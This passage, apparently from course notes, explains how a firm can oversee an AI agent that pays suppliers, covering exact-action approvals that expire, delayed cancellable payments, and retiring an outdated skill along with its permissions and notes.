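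Approving an exact action means approving its specific details, which for a payment would be the amount, supplier, bank account and invoice. "Pay the overdue suppliers" would not be specific enough, because the agent would still be choosing whom to pay and how much. In the lecture's example, the approval works only once and expires after 15 minutes, and the harness checks the details again immediately before acting. If someone changed the supplier's bank account after the approval, the harness would refuse to pay and ask for approval again.

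The firm can also make some payments reversible for a while by having the agent schedule them for the following morning, so staff can cancel them before then. The delay matters little for most invoices, though a supplier whose payment is already overdue may object.

### Retiring a tool

A tool that passed every step can still become unsuitable. Li notes that skill libraries become outdated as tasks, tools, models and safety requirements change. Frequent use doesn't show that a skill is still worth keeping, because one benchmark in Li's survey found that agents can use skills often without gaining much. The firm should repeat its test with and without the overdue-suppliers skill whenever it changes the agent's model or its own payment policy.

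If the skill no longer helps, the firm should remove it along with any permissions, logins and scheduled jobs that only the skill needed. It should keep a copy where the agent can't load it, in case an auditor later asks why the firm paid one supplier before another. Staff should also search the agent's notes for the skill's advice. If the agent wrote down "small suppliers can wait", it may keep following that rule after the skill is removed.
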